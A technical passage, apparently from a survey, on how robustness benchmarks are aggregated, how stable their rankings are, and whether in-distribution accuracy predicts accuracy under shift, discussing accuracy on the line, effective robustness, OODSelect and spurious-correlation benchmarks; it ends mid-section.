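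Many leaderboards report an average win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods that a method wins. As *fev-bench* (2025) shows, this always gives the same order as mean rank. If $\bar r$ is a method's mean rank among $M$ methods, and a tie counts as half a win, its average win rate is

$$W=1-\frac{\bar r-1}{M-1}.$$

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, point out that researchers can benefit from this weakness by including weaker variants of their own method. Suppose a new method has $k$ such variants. Where the older method wins, it finishes one place ahead of the new method. Where the new method wins, all its variants also beat the older one, which finishes $k+1$ places behind. The new method then has the better mean rank if its share of wins $p$ satisfies

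$$p(k+1)>1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{k+2}.$$

With no variants, a method has to win on more than half of the datasets, but with three it needs to win on just over 20%. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon test or a simple count of wins.

Pairwise comparisons avoid the influence of a third method but may not produce a ranking. Method A can beat B on most datasets, while B beats C on most and C beats A on most. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge. Their voters were measures of accuracy and efficiency rather than datasets. They also proved that cycles cannot occur if the voters' rankings have certain structures, for example if the models can be placed on a line so that each voter ranks them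 by their distance from its own point on that line.

In SubpopBench, CRT beats each of the other 15 methods on more datasets than it loses to them, so no cycle affects first place. However, its margin over ReWeightCRT is only five datasets to four, with three ties.

One advantage of mean win rate over the mean score is that it can be harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 language tasks, the median over 4,507 models was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the mean score, and 12 under both the median score and pairwise majority. The calculation assumes that training on a task is enough to put the model first on it. A rule that resists this kind of manipulation can still be manipulated by adding weak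 variants.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, study how much irrelevant changes can alter a ranking. They start from Arrow's theorem in voting theory, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three datasets and three models, no rule based only on rankings can always produce a complete order while meeting three conditions: no single dataset dictates the result, a model that beats another on every dataset ranks above it, and the order of two models does not depend on a third.

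Arrow's theorem does not say how large the problem is in practice, and it does not cover mean scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measure two properties. The first, diversity, is how much the datasets disagree about the order of models. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $n$ datasets, $\bar R$ is the average of these sums and $m$ is the number of models, diversity is

$$1-\frac{12\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

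It is 0 when every dataset gives the same order and close to 1 when the orders are random.

The second property, sensitivity, is the largest change found in the ranking after irrelevant changes to the benchmark. For benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change is adding some of the remaining models to a ranking of the top 20%. For benchmarks that use mean scores, it is replacing some of the labels in each dataset with random ones. Random labels shrink the differences between models on a dataset without changing their order, so this amounts to giving the datasets different weights.

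More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Across seven benchmarks with mean scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest change in any model's rank. Across 11 benchmarks with win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The graphs also include artificial benchmarks with identical tasks or random scores. If the correlations include them, they may overstate the relationship among real benchmarks.

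Real benchmarks still differ widely. GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and label noise could reverse the order of 11% of its model pairs. The more varied OpenLLM leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and noise could reverse 54%. These are worst cases, from a search that could leave as few as about 1% of a dataset's labels intact. When the search had to leave at least half of the labels intact, it could still reverse 13% of OpenLLM's pairs.

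The same formula gives SubpopBench a diversity of 0.72 for its 16 distinct methods across 12 datasets, much closer to OpenLLM's value than to GLUE's. Some of this disagreement between datasets is noise among methods with nearly equal scores. Replacing about 17% of the Waterbirds test labels with random ones, evenly across groups, would also be enough to erase DFR's first-place lead over CRT in the mean score.

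Using only similar datasets could make the ranking more stable, but the suite would then cover fewer kinds of shift. Methods rank differently across SubpopBench's datasets partly because its designers wanted to include shifts that favor different methods. Separate rankings for each type of shift would preserve these differences, although each ranking would be based on only a few datasets.

### Whether a mean represents its parts

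A mean can also mislead if one kind of example dominates the data. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. They divided each benchmark into subdomains by grouping questions that a model responds to similarly, then measured how evenly the model performs across them.

Let $w_i$ be the share of questions in subdomain $i$ of $k$, $a_i$ the model's accuracy there, and $\mu$ its overall accuracy. Their measure, HARMONY, gives each subdomain a mass

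$$p_i\propto w_i\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

and then calculates the normalized entropy of these masses, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i/\log k$. The result is close to 1 when the subdomains are similar in size and the model's accuracy in each is near its overall accuracy. It falls when a few subdomains dominate or when accuracy in some is far from the average.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed overly similar questions, taking more from the less even benchmarks, those with low HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Some of this difference reflects how many questions they removed from each benchmark. The results show changes in accuracy but do not establish that the order of models changed.

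HARMONY barely reflects the size of the accuracy gaps between subdomains, because $b$ usually grows with the spread of the accuracies. A model that scores 40%, 60% and 80% on three equal subdomains gets the same value, 0.98, as one that scores 58%, 60% and 62%. A user worried about the worst subdomain still needs the accuracy on each one.

Averaging results across a robustness suite also requires choosing how to weight subdomains. Six of SubpopBench's 12 datasets contain everyday photographs, four are medical and two contain general text, so photographs get half the weight in the mean. Giving the three kinds of data equal weight puts CRT first at 66.8%, followed by DFR at 66.3% and ReWeightCRT at 65.8%. Neither weighting is right for every user, and averaging only validated benchmarks would still require choosing weights.

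### A large test from another field

Few robustness studies have enough datasets to show how often a different selection of datasets would change the winner, but one study of offline policy learning does. In offline policy learning, an algorithm learns to control a robot or play a game from recorded actions, without practicing during training. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. They scaled the scores so that random actions score 0 and the expert who generated the data scores 1.

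They summarize the scores in two ways. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from expert performance:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(1-x_j,0),$$

where $x_j$ is the scaled score on dataset $j$. A failure increases the gap, but a score above 1 cannot compensate for it. On a group of simulated movement tasks called MuJoCo, an algorithm called IQL had the best interquartile mean, while ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, had the smallest optimality gap.

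The choice of datasets had a larger effect. ACT ranked first on both measures across the full set of 57 datasets with continuous actions, such as movements of a robot's joints. Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often another algorithm came first on both measures:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
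| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. Part of this decline is automatic, because a larger subset shares more of its datasets with the full set. The table also counts only subsets on which the two measures agree about the new winner, so the winner on a single measure may change more often. Omi and colleagues searched the subsets and found one with 10 datasets and another with 12 that put two other algorithms clearly first.

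Rankings also carried over poorly between datasets with different kinds of expert, such as humans, scripted programs and trained policies. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about 0.17 between these categories, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. A suite built around one kind of expert may therefore give a stable ranking that doesn't apply to other kinds.

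Tuning also changed the ranking. On 49 datasets, IQL ranked below another algorithm, BCQ, when both ran with their original code and published or closely matched settings. After Omi and colleagues tuned both algorithms, IQL ranked above BCQ on both measures. With continuous actions, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. In 92% of cases across all the algorithms and datasets, performance varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds.

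These results come from control tasks, so the percentages do not transfer directly to image or text classifiers under distribution shift. But they show that a suite of 10 to 20 datasets can be too small to identify the best method reliably, even when researchers tune every method extensively. SubpopBench has 12 datasets and uses 16 hyperparameter settings per method on each, compared with about 200 settings in most of Omi and colleagues' searches.

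## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

If ID accuracy closely predicted OOD accuracy, the choice of metric, datasets and aggregation rule would matter much less. A developer could pick the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to do best under the shift too. On many benchmarks, ID accuracy does closely predict OOD accuracy across hundreds of models. Researchers disagree about whether this supports relying on ordinary training or suggests that the benchmarks do not test what they should.

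### Accuracy on the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Of these classifiers, 78 were standard models, trained on only the ImageNet training data with no special technique for robustness. Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00. For ObjectNet, the $R^2$ was 0.95.

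Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other data, using more than 3,000 models ranging from nearest-neighbor classifiers to vision transformers. The table shows how well a straight line fits the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
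|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

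Researchers call such a strong positive linear relation "accuracy on the line". Changing a model's hyperparameters, training duration or number of training examples usually moved it along the line.

The line is straighter after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose the transformed OOD accuracy is always 0.7 times the transformed ID accuracy. Raising ID accuracy from 80% to 90% then raises OOD accuracy from 72.2% to 81.5%, or about 0.9 points for each ID point. Raising it from 95% to 99% raises OOD accuracy from 87.5% to 94.8%, or about 1.8 points for each ID point, so the relation is a curve on ordinary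 axes.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line appears. Each of two classes has normally distributed features, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the mean by $a$ and the standard deviation by $c$, and moves the mean by a further vector $\delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\theta\cdot\delta}{c\,\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

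If $\delta$ points in a random direction independent of the classifier and there are many features, it is almost perpendicular to $\theta$. The last term is then close to zero, which leaves a line with slope $a/c$. A spurious correlation breaks this assumption. Models trained on the same data tend to rely on the same misleading feature, so a shift in that feature is not random with respect to their weights.

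### Effective robustness

If better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy anyway, a higher OOD score does not show that a technique made a model more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-b(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)),$$

where $b(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line for standard models gives at ID accuracy $x$.

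They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Under the shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the other's from 90% to 76%. On the invented line above, standard models with these ID accuracies would reach 72.2% and 81.5%, so effective robustness is +2.8 points for the weaker model and −5.5 for the stronger one. The stronger model therefore has higher OOD accuracy but lower effective robustness. A developer deploying one of them on the shifted data should still choose the stronger model. Effective robustness is for researchers who want to know whether a technique improves OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy would predict.

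A technique can also raise effective robustness by lowering ID accuracy, without improving OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues check for this with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a technique is added to a model. One of their tests measures whether a classifier stays correct across neighboring video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the same training lowered ResNet-50's OOD accuracy by 8.5 points on average.

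Most techniques gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, on the natural shifts in the study. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below its predicted accuracy. Effective robustness on artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the shift, with extra training data adding up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

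### The case for improving ordinary accuracy

The best argument for concentrating on ID accuracy is that it works for shifts with very different causes, including new cameras, later satellite images and artificial fog. ID test data are also easy to get, whereas developers often have no data from where the model will be used. Few specialized techniques have done better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM matched the specialized methods in DomainBed, as one would expect if those methods mostly move models along the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues conclude that improving ID accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy on the shifts where that line holds, though they leave open whether it is the best way to improve it.

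This argument is stronger for broad progress than for choosing between similar methods. The models in these studies range from very weak to very strong, and a wide range raises $R^2$. If the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, then among models whose ID accuracies are spread only $k$ times as widely,

$$R^2_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{k^2R^2}{k^2R^2+1-R^2}.$$

If the spread in ID accuracy were a fifth as large, $R^2$ would fall from 0.984 to 0.71 on FMoW and from 0.881 to 0.23 for pretrained models on iWildCam. Methods in a benchmark table often lie within a point or two of each other, so ID accuracy can be a poor guide to which method should rank first even when it is an excellent guide to which generation of models is better.

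Pretraining can also put models on a different line, as it did on iWildCam. When Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10, the models lost less accuracy than the usual line predicts. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the training distribution.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues report clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise independently to every pixel gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, while adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference because the second kind of noise changes the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction.

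In these cases, ID accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the two can even be inversely correlated, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started with ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in random seed. They kept each network's features fixed and retrained its last layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all ten networks, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

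These models differed little in ID accuracy, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, perhaps because the later ID gains came from features specific to the training hospitals.

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result with their own models by keeping only those trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, and differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one.

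Inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy appeared to some extent on four of five further datasets. They were clear on Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers from different years. On both, the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy was generally not the one with the highest OOD accuracy. Benchmarks that use training-domain validation cannot test whether such a trade-off exists, because they keep only the models with the best ID accuracy and discard any that gave up some ID accuracy for a larger OOD gain.

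The trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 applies to this set of models, which differed only in their last layer. It is not a fixed property of the data, because other methods have exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise (wrong labels) combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can also be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

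To fit mislabeled training examples, a model may give weight to nuisance features that happen to single them out. Suppose the useful feature contributes 1 to the score for the correct class, and ten nuisance features each have a weight of 0.2. If each nuisance feature stays within 0.1 of zero on ID data, together they change the score by at most 0.2 and no prediction changes. If a shift moves each by 1 in the wrong direction, they change the score by 2 and reverse the prediction. OOD accuracy can therefore fall when further training raises ID accuracy but also fits more of the wrong labels.

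Label noise has a different effect in Colored MNIST. In the version Salaudeen and Koyejo use, it makes shape less predictive of the label than color on the usual training domains. Without the noise, shape would predict the label almost perfectly, and the best classifier would gain little from using color.

### When a shift exposes a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark meant to test robustness to spurious correlations should not show accuracy on the line. On their account, exceptions like those above are what a suitable benchmark should produce, and most of the leading benchmarks that do show accuracy on the line are unsuitable for that purpose.

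Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and a model learned to detect the tube. This shortcut will also work at a second hospital if it too takes most of its X-rays after treatment, so only X-rays of untreated patients would reveal the problem.

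*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, states the condition in words: the link between the non-causal feature and the label must either reverse in the OOD data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

A worked example shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose a classifier adds up a core feature and a background feature, each with unit variance, and gives the background a weight $\tau$ relative to the core feature. In both features, the class means in training are $1$ and $-1$. In the OOD data, the background means become $r$ and $-r$, so $r$ measures how much of the link survives. Accuracy is then

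$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+\tau r}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),$$

with $r=1$ for ID data.

| Weight on background | ID | OOD, $r=0.8$ | OOD, $r=0.5$ | OOD, $r=0$ | OOD, $r=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier with $\tau=1$ has the highest possible ID accuracy, so ERM would find it with enough data. When $r=0.8$, relying more on the background improves both ID and OOD accuracy, which produces accuracy on the line, and ERM's OOD accuracy is 5.7 points higher than that of a method that ignores the background. When the link reverses, so does the order of the models, and ERM loses by 34.1 points. When $r=0.5$, OOD accuracy rises and then falls as reliance on the background increases, much as it did for the varied classifiers on Camelyon17. The classifier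 with $\tau=1$ has lower OOD accuracy than one that ignores the background only when $r$ is below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. A test in which the background loses half its strength would therefore not reveal that relying on it is risky.

Strong accuracy on the line is therefore evidence that a benchmark is a poor test of spurious correlations, but the absence of a line isn't enough to make it a good one. Adding pixel noise to CIFAR-10 breaks the line without introducing a spurious correlation, and a shift so severe that every model fails also leaves no line. Stanford HAI reports advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, but applying it also requires checking why the line is missing.

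### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They list a few well-specified exceptions and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features and labels occur together.

FMoW clearly fails the condition, since Miller and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.984. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between ID and OOD accuracy of 0.95 on VLCS, 0.89 on Terra Incognita and 0.81 on PACS, each with one domain held out, so those datasets fail too. Colored MNIST meets the condition by design when −90% is the test domain, because the link between color and label reverses. Waterbirds plausibly meets it too, since the background is not linked to bird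 type in the test data and Teney and colleagues observed a trade-off.

Studies disagree about Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend and Teney and colleagues found an inverse one, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two hospitals. Those two hospitals supply 129,838 and 146,722 images, far more than either of the hospitals that WILDS holds out, so the high correlations seem to come from hospitals that WILDS uses for training, not from the distinctive one that it reserves for the test. Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift on a dataset can apparently depend on which domain is held out.

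*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction on theoretical grounds. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, which favors methods that use groups or compare statistics between domains. The shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtler and involve many features at once. The amount of data also matters. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiment, ERM trailed a reference model trained on gray digits by 13 points with 500 training examples, but by only 3 points with 2,000.

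### Searching for reversed subsets

A test set can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such examples without any group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the training domains. For chest X-rays there were 1,800.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on ID test data and apply the probit transform.
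3. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly, with $Z_{ij}=1$ if model $i$ is right about example $j$ and 0 otherwise.
4. Give every example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The OOD accuracy of model $i$ is then the weighted average $\sum_j s_jZ_{ij}/\sum_j s_j$, again followed by the probit transform.
5. Choose a subset size $S$ and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

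$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s})+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term makes the correlation as negative as possible, and the second keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The search in step 5 uses only 60% of the models. Another 20% are for choosing its settings, and the reported correlation comes from the remaining 20%.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the threshold for what the paper calls accuracy on the inverse line. The shares are calculated from the counts and differ slightly from the paper's percentages. The last column shows the correlation on the same number of examples, taken from those that models most often get wrong.

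| Dataset | Subset / all OOD examples | Share | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 / 71,433 | 77.0% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 / 52,823 | 47.3% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 / 146,722 | 40.9% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
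| VLCS | 800 / 2,656 | 30.1% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 / 129,838 | 27.0% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 / 6,122 | 24.5% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 250 / 3,929 | 6.4% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For the chest X-rays, the paper's main figure shows correlations of 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset, while its detailed results list 0.85 and −0.46. The subset's correlation is clearly negative in both.

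Rank correlation matters more than linear correlation for choosing between methods, because it depends only on the order of the models. It is positive for PACS and for hospital 5, so a few extreme models probably account for the negative linear correlation in those two cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but at these subset sizes that is true of only five of the seven cases.

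The search can also miss some subsets. For hospital 4, it found a correlation of −0.99 with 5,000 images but only 0.07 with 2,500. Larger subsets than those in the table may therefore exist.

### Does the search guarantee its own result?

An obvious objection is that anyone who picks examples to reverse a correlation will succeed. Among tens of thousands of examples, weak models will by chance get some right that strong models get wrong. Selecting examples by model error has distorted a benchmark before. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

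The strongest evidence against this objection comes from about 360 held-out models. If the selected X-rays reflected chance errors among the roughly 1,080 models used in the search, the held-out models should show the usual positive correlation on those X-rays, but they show a negative one. Random subsets of the same size keep a correlation of 0.84, so the smaller test set does not explain the reversal.

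New models could still share quirks with the ones used in the search, as a ResNet-50 does with a ResNet-152. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each architecture family, such as the ResNets, kept entirely among either the search models or the new ones. The strength of the correlation changed, but they report the same conclusion. They illustrate this check with the chest X-rays, which already had the strongest reversal.

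The comparison with the hardest examples is less decisive. The paper describes the correlation on them as near zero, and for small subsets it is often exactly zero. But examples that every model gets wrong cannot distinguish between models, so we learn little from those zeros. For larger subsets, the results vary. With 7,500 chest X-rays, the correlation is −0.44 on the hardest images and −0.98 on those OODSelect chose, so OODSelect finds something beyond difficulty. With 5,000 images from hospital 5, the correlations are −0.44 and −0.43, so selecting images by difficulty alone works as well as OODSelect's search.

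Even a genuine reversal can look larger than it is. Suppose a strong and a weak model classify 100 images:

| Images | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | All correct | All correct |
| 10 | All correct | All wrong |
| 30 | All wrong | All correct |
| **All 100** | **70%** | **90%** |

The strong model leads by 20 points overall, but on the 70 images in the top two rows it scores 86% and the weak model scores 100%. Those images make up 70% of the data, yet the strong model misses only ten that the weak model gets right. Adding images that all models get right enlarges a subset without changing which model does better on it. The 77% figure for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom better models do worse.

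Testing on held-out models also doesn't explain why a subset behaves as it does. Label errors are one possible cause. In a two-class task, if all the labels for a set of patients are wrong, a model that classifies 90% of them correctly will score only 10%, so better models will consistently score lower. The medical records offer some evidence of a more meaningful pattern. The label "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, applies to 61% of all the OOD X-rays and 68% of the selected ones, while the share with no finding is nearly the same in both groups.

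For photographs the evidence is weaker. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, and the descriptions were inconsistent. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although the dataset consists of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, also did not find the reversed subsets.

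### Vision-language models on the same subsets

The reversal largely disappears for vision-language models used without further training. On the selected examples, the correlation between their ID and OOD accuracy was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness. These models did not learn the task from the benchmark's training domains, so the "ID" examples are no more familiar to them than the selected ones, or pretraining may have included both sets. Either way, the benchmark does not test how these models handle a move from familiar to unfamiliar data, as it does for a model trained on its ID data.

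The result is evidence that label errors don't fully explain the reversal. If wrong labels caused most of it, better vision-language models should also score lower on the selected examples. The result fits better with shortcuts that models learn from particular training domains. But this evidence would be weak for any dataset on which the vision-language models were close to guessing.

### Are correlations that hold in aggregate spurious?

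Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a rival reading, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation generalizes if it helps on the OOD data as a whole. On this reading, it is a misuse of the word to call the correlation spurious because it fails on a selected part of the data. Every useful feature misleads on some examples. A doctor who relies on a symptom that gives the right diagnosis nine times in ten is not making an error of method, even though someone could later group together the patients who were misdiagnosed.

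Average accuracy over a broad population can hide harm to part of it. For example, training and test data may both contain historical links between occupation and gender, so a model that relies on those links will still score well while failing people who do not fit the pattern.

Which reading is more useful depends on how stable the mixture of examples is. In the example with 100 images, the strong model stays ahead as long as the reversed subset makes up less than 87.5% of the data. If the mixture at a new hospital will resemble the full test set, the aggregate correlation is the right guide, and it supports choosing the strong model. If the mixture could shift far toward the subset, the ranking could reverse, as it does between majority and minority groups.

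Unlike those groups, an OODSelect subset has no simple definition. A hospital can count its patients who are blond or have pacemakers, but it cannot easily tell how many of its X-rays resemble the selected ones. Until someone identifies what the selected examples have in common, a negative correlation on them is a reason to investigate a model, but not to choose a different one.

The paper's versions also differ in how strongly they state the general claim. The preprint says that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of aggregation, while the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings says only that it "can be". The results for chest X-rays and CivilComments support the weaker wording well. The stronger wording is hard to defend for PACS, because the search found a negative linear correlation on at most 250 of 3,929 images, and the rank correlation on those images was still positive.

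## How to test whether a benchmark measures what it claims

When two benchmarks rank the same methods differently, a developer has to decide which to trust. Averaging their results does not help if one measures something irrelevant. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) proposes three tests for these benchmarks and a way to find the one most relevant to a new dataset.

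One test starts from differences in how the datasets in SubpopBench rank methods. Methods with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds tend to have lower worst-group accuracy on NICO++. DFR, for example, ranks first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA are only weakly correlated, and rankings differ in similar ways across the datasets in WILDS.

### DFR on NICO++

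SubpopBench's main results put DFR first on NICO++, with 38.0%, which Yang and colleagues obtained without group labels. Bell and colleagues based their ranking on SubpopBench results from a different setting, in which methods had group labels in both training and validation. For that setting, Yang and colleagues chose each method's best model on the test data.

| Group labels available in | DFR, worst group | ERM, worst group | DFR's rank | DFR, adjusted accuracy | ERM, adjusted accuracy |
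|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 23.7 | 37.6 | 18th of 19 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| Validation only | 39.3 | 40.0 | 2nd of 17 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| Neither | 38.0 | 35.0 | 1st of 17 | 82.4 | 84.9 |

The available labels probably determine what DFR balances when it retrains the last layer on the validation data. It can balance NICO++'s 360 combinations of class and setting with full labels, but only the 60 classes when the training data has no group labels.

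The validation set has at most 25 images per combination, and fewer for some. If the smallest combination has three images and DFR cuts all the others to that size, it retrains on only 1,080 of the 8,726 images. Yang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits DFR's drop of about 7 points in adjusted accuracy, which is too large to come from a few unlucky images. ReWeightCRT, the only method ranked below DFR, has an adjusted accuracy of 84.3%, slightly above ERM's, so its last place may come from one very small group.

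The negative correlation is weak, and its sign depends on one method, DFR. Across the 19 methods with full labels, the correlation is −0.15 with DFR and +0.18 without it. Without group labels, it is +0.39 with DFR and −0.12 without it. None of these values differs significantly from zero. The results support the claim that the two benchmarks rank methods differently, but not that methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

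Repeating a benchmark can also change which method performs best. Bell and colleagues reran the methods with full group labels but chose models on validation data. The best method changed on at least five of the eight datasets that the two studies share. On Waterbirds it changed from DFR to LISA, and on NICO++ from CRT to Focal, which gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from noise or model selection.

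### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

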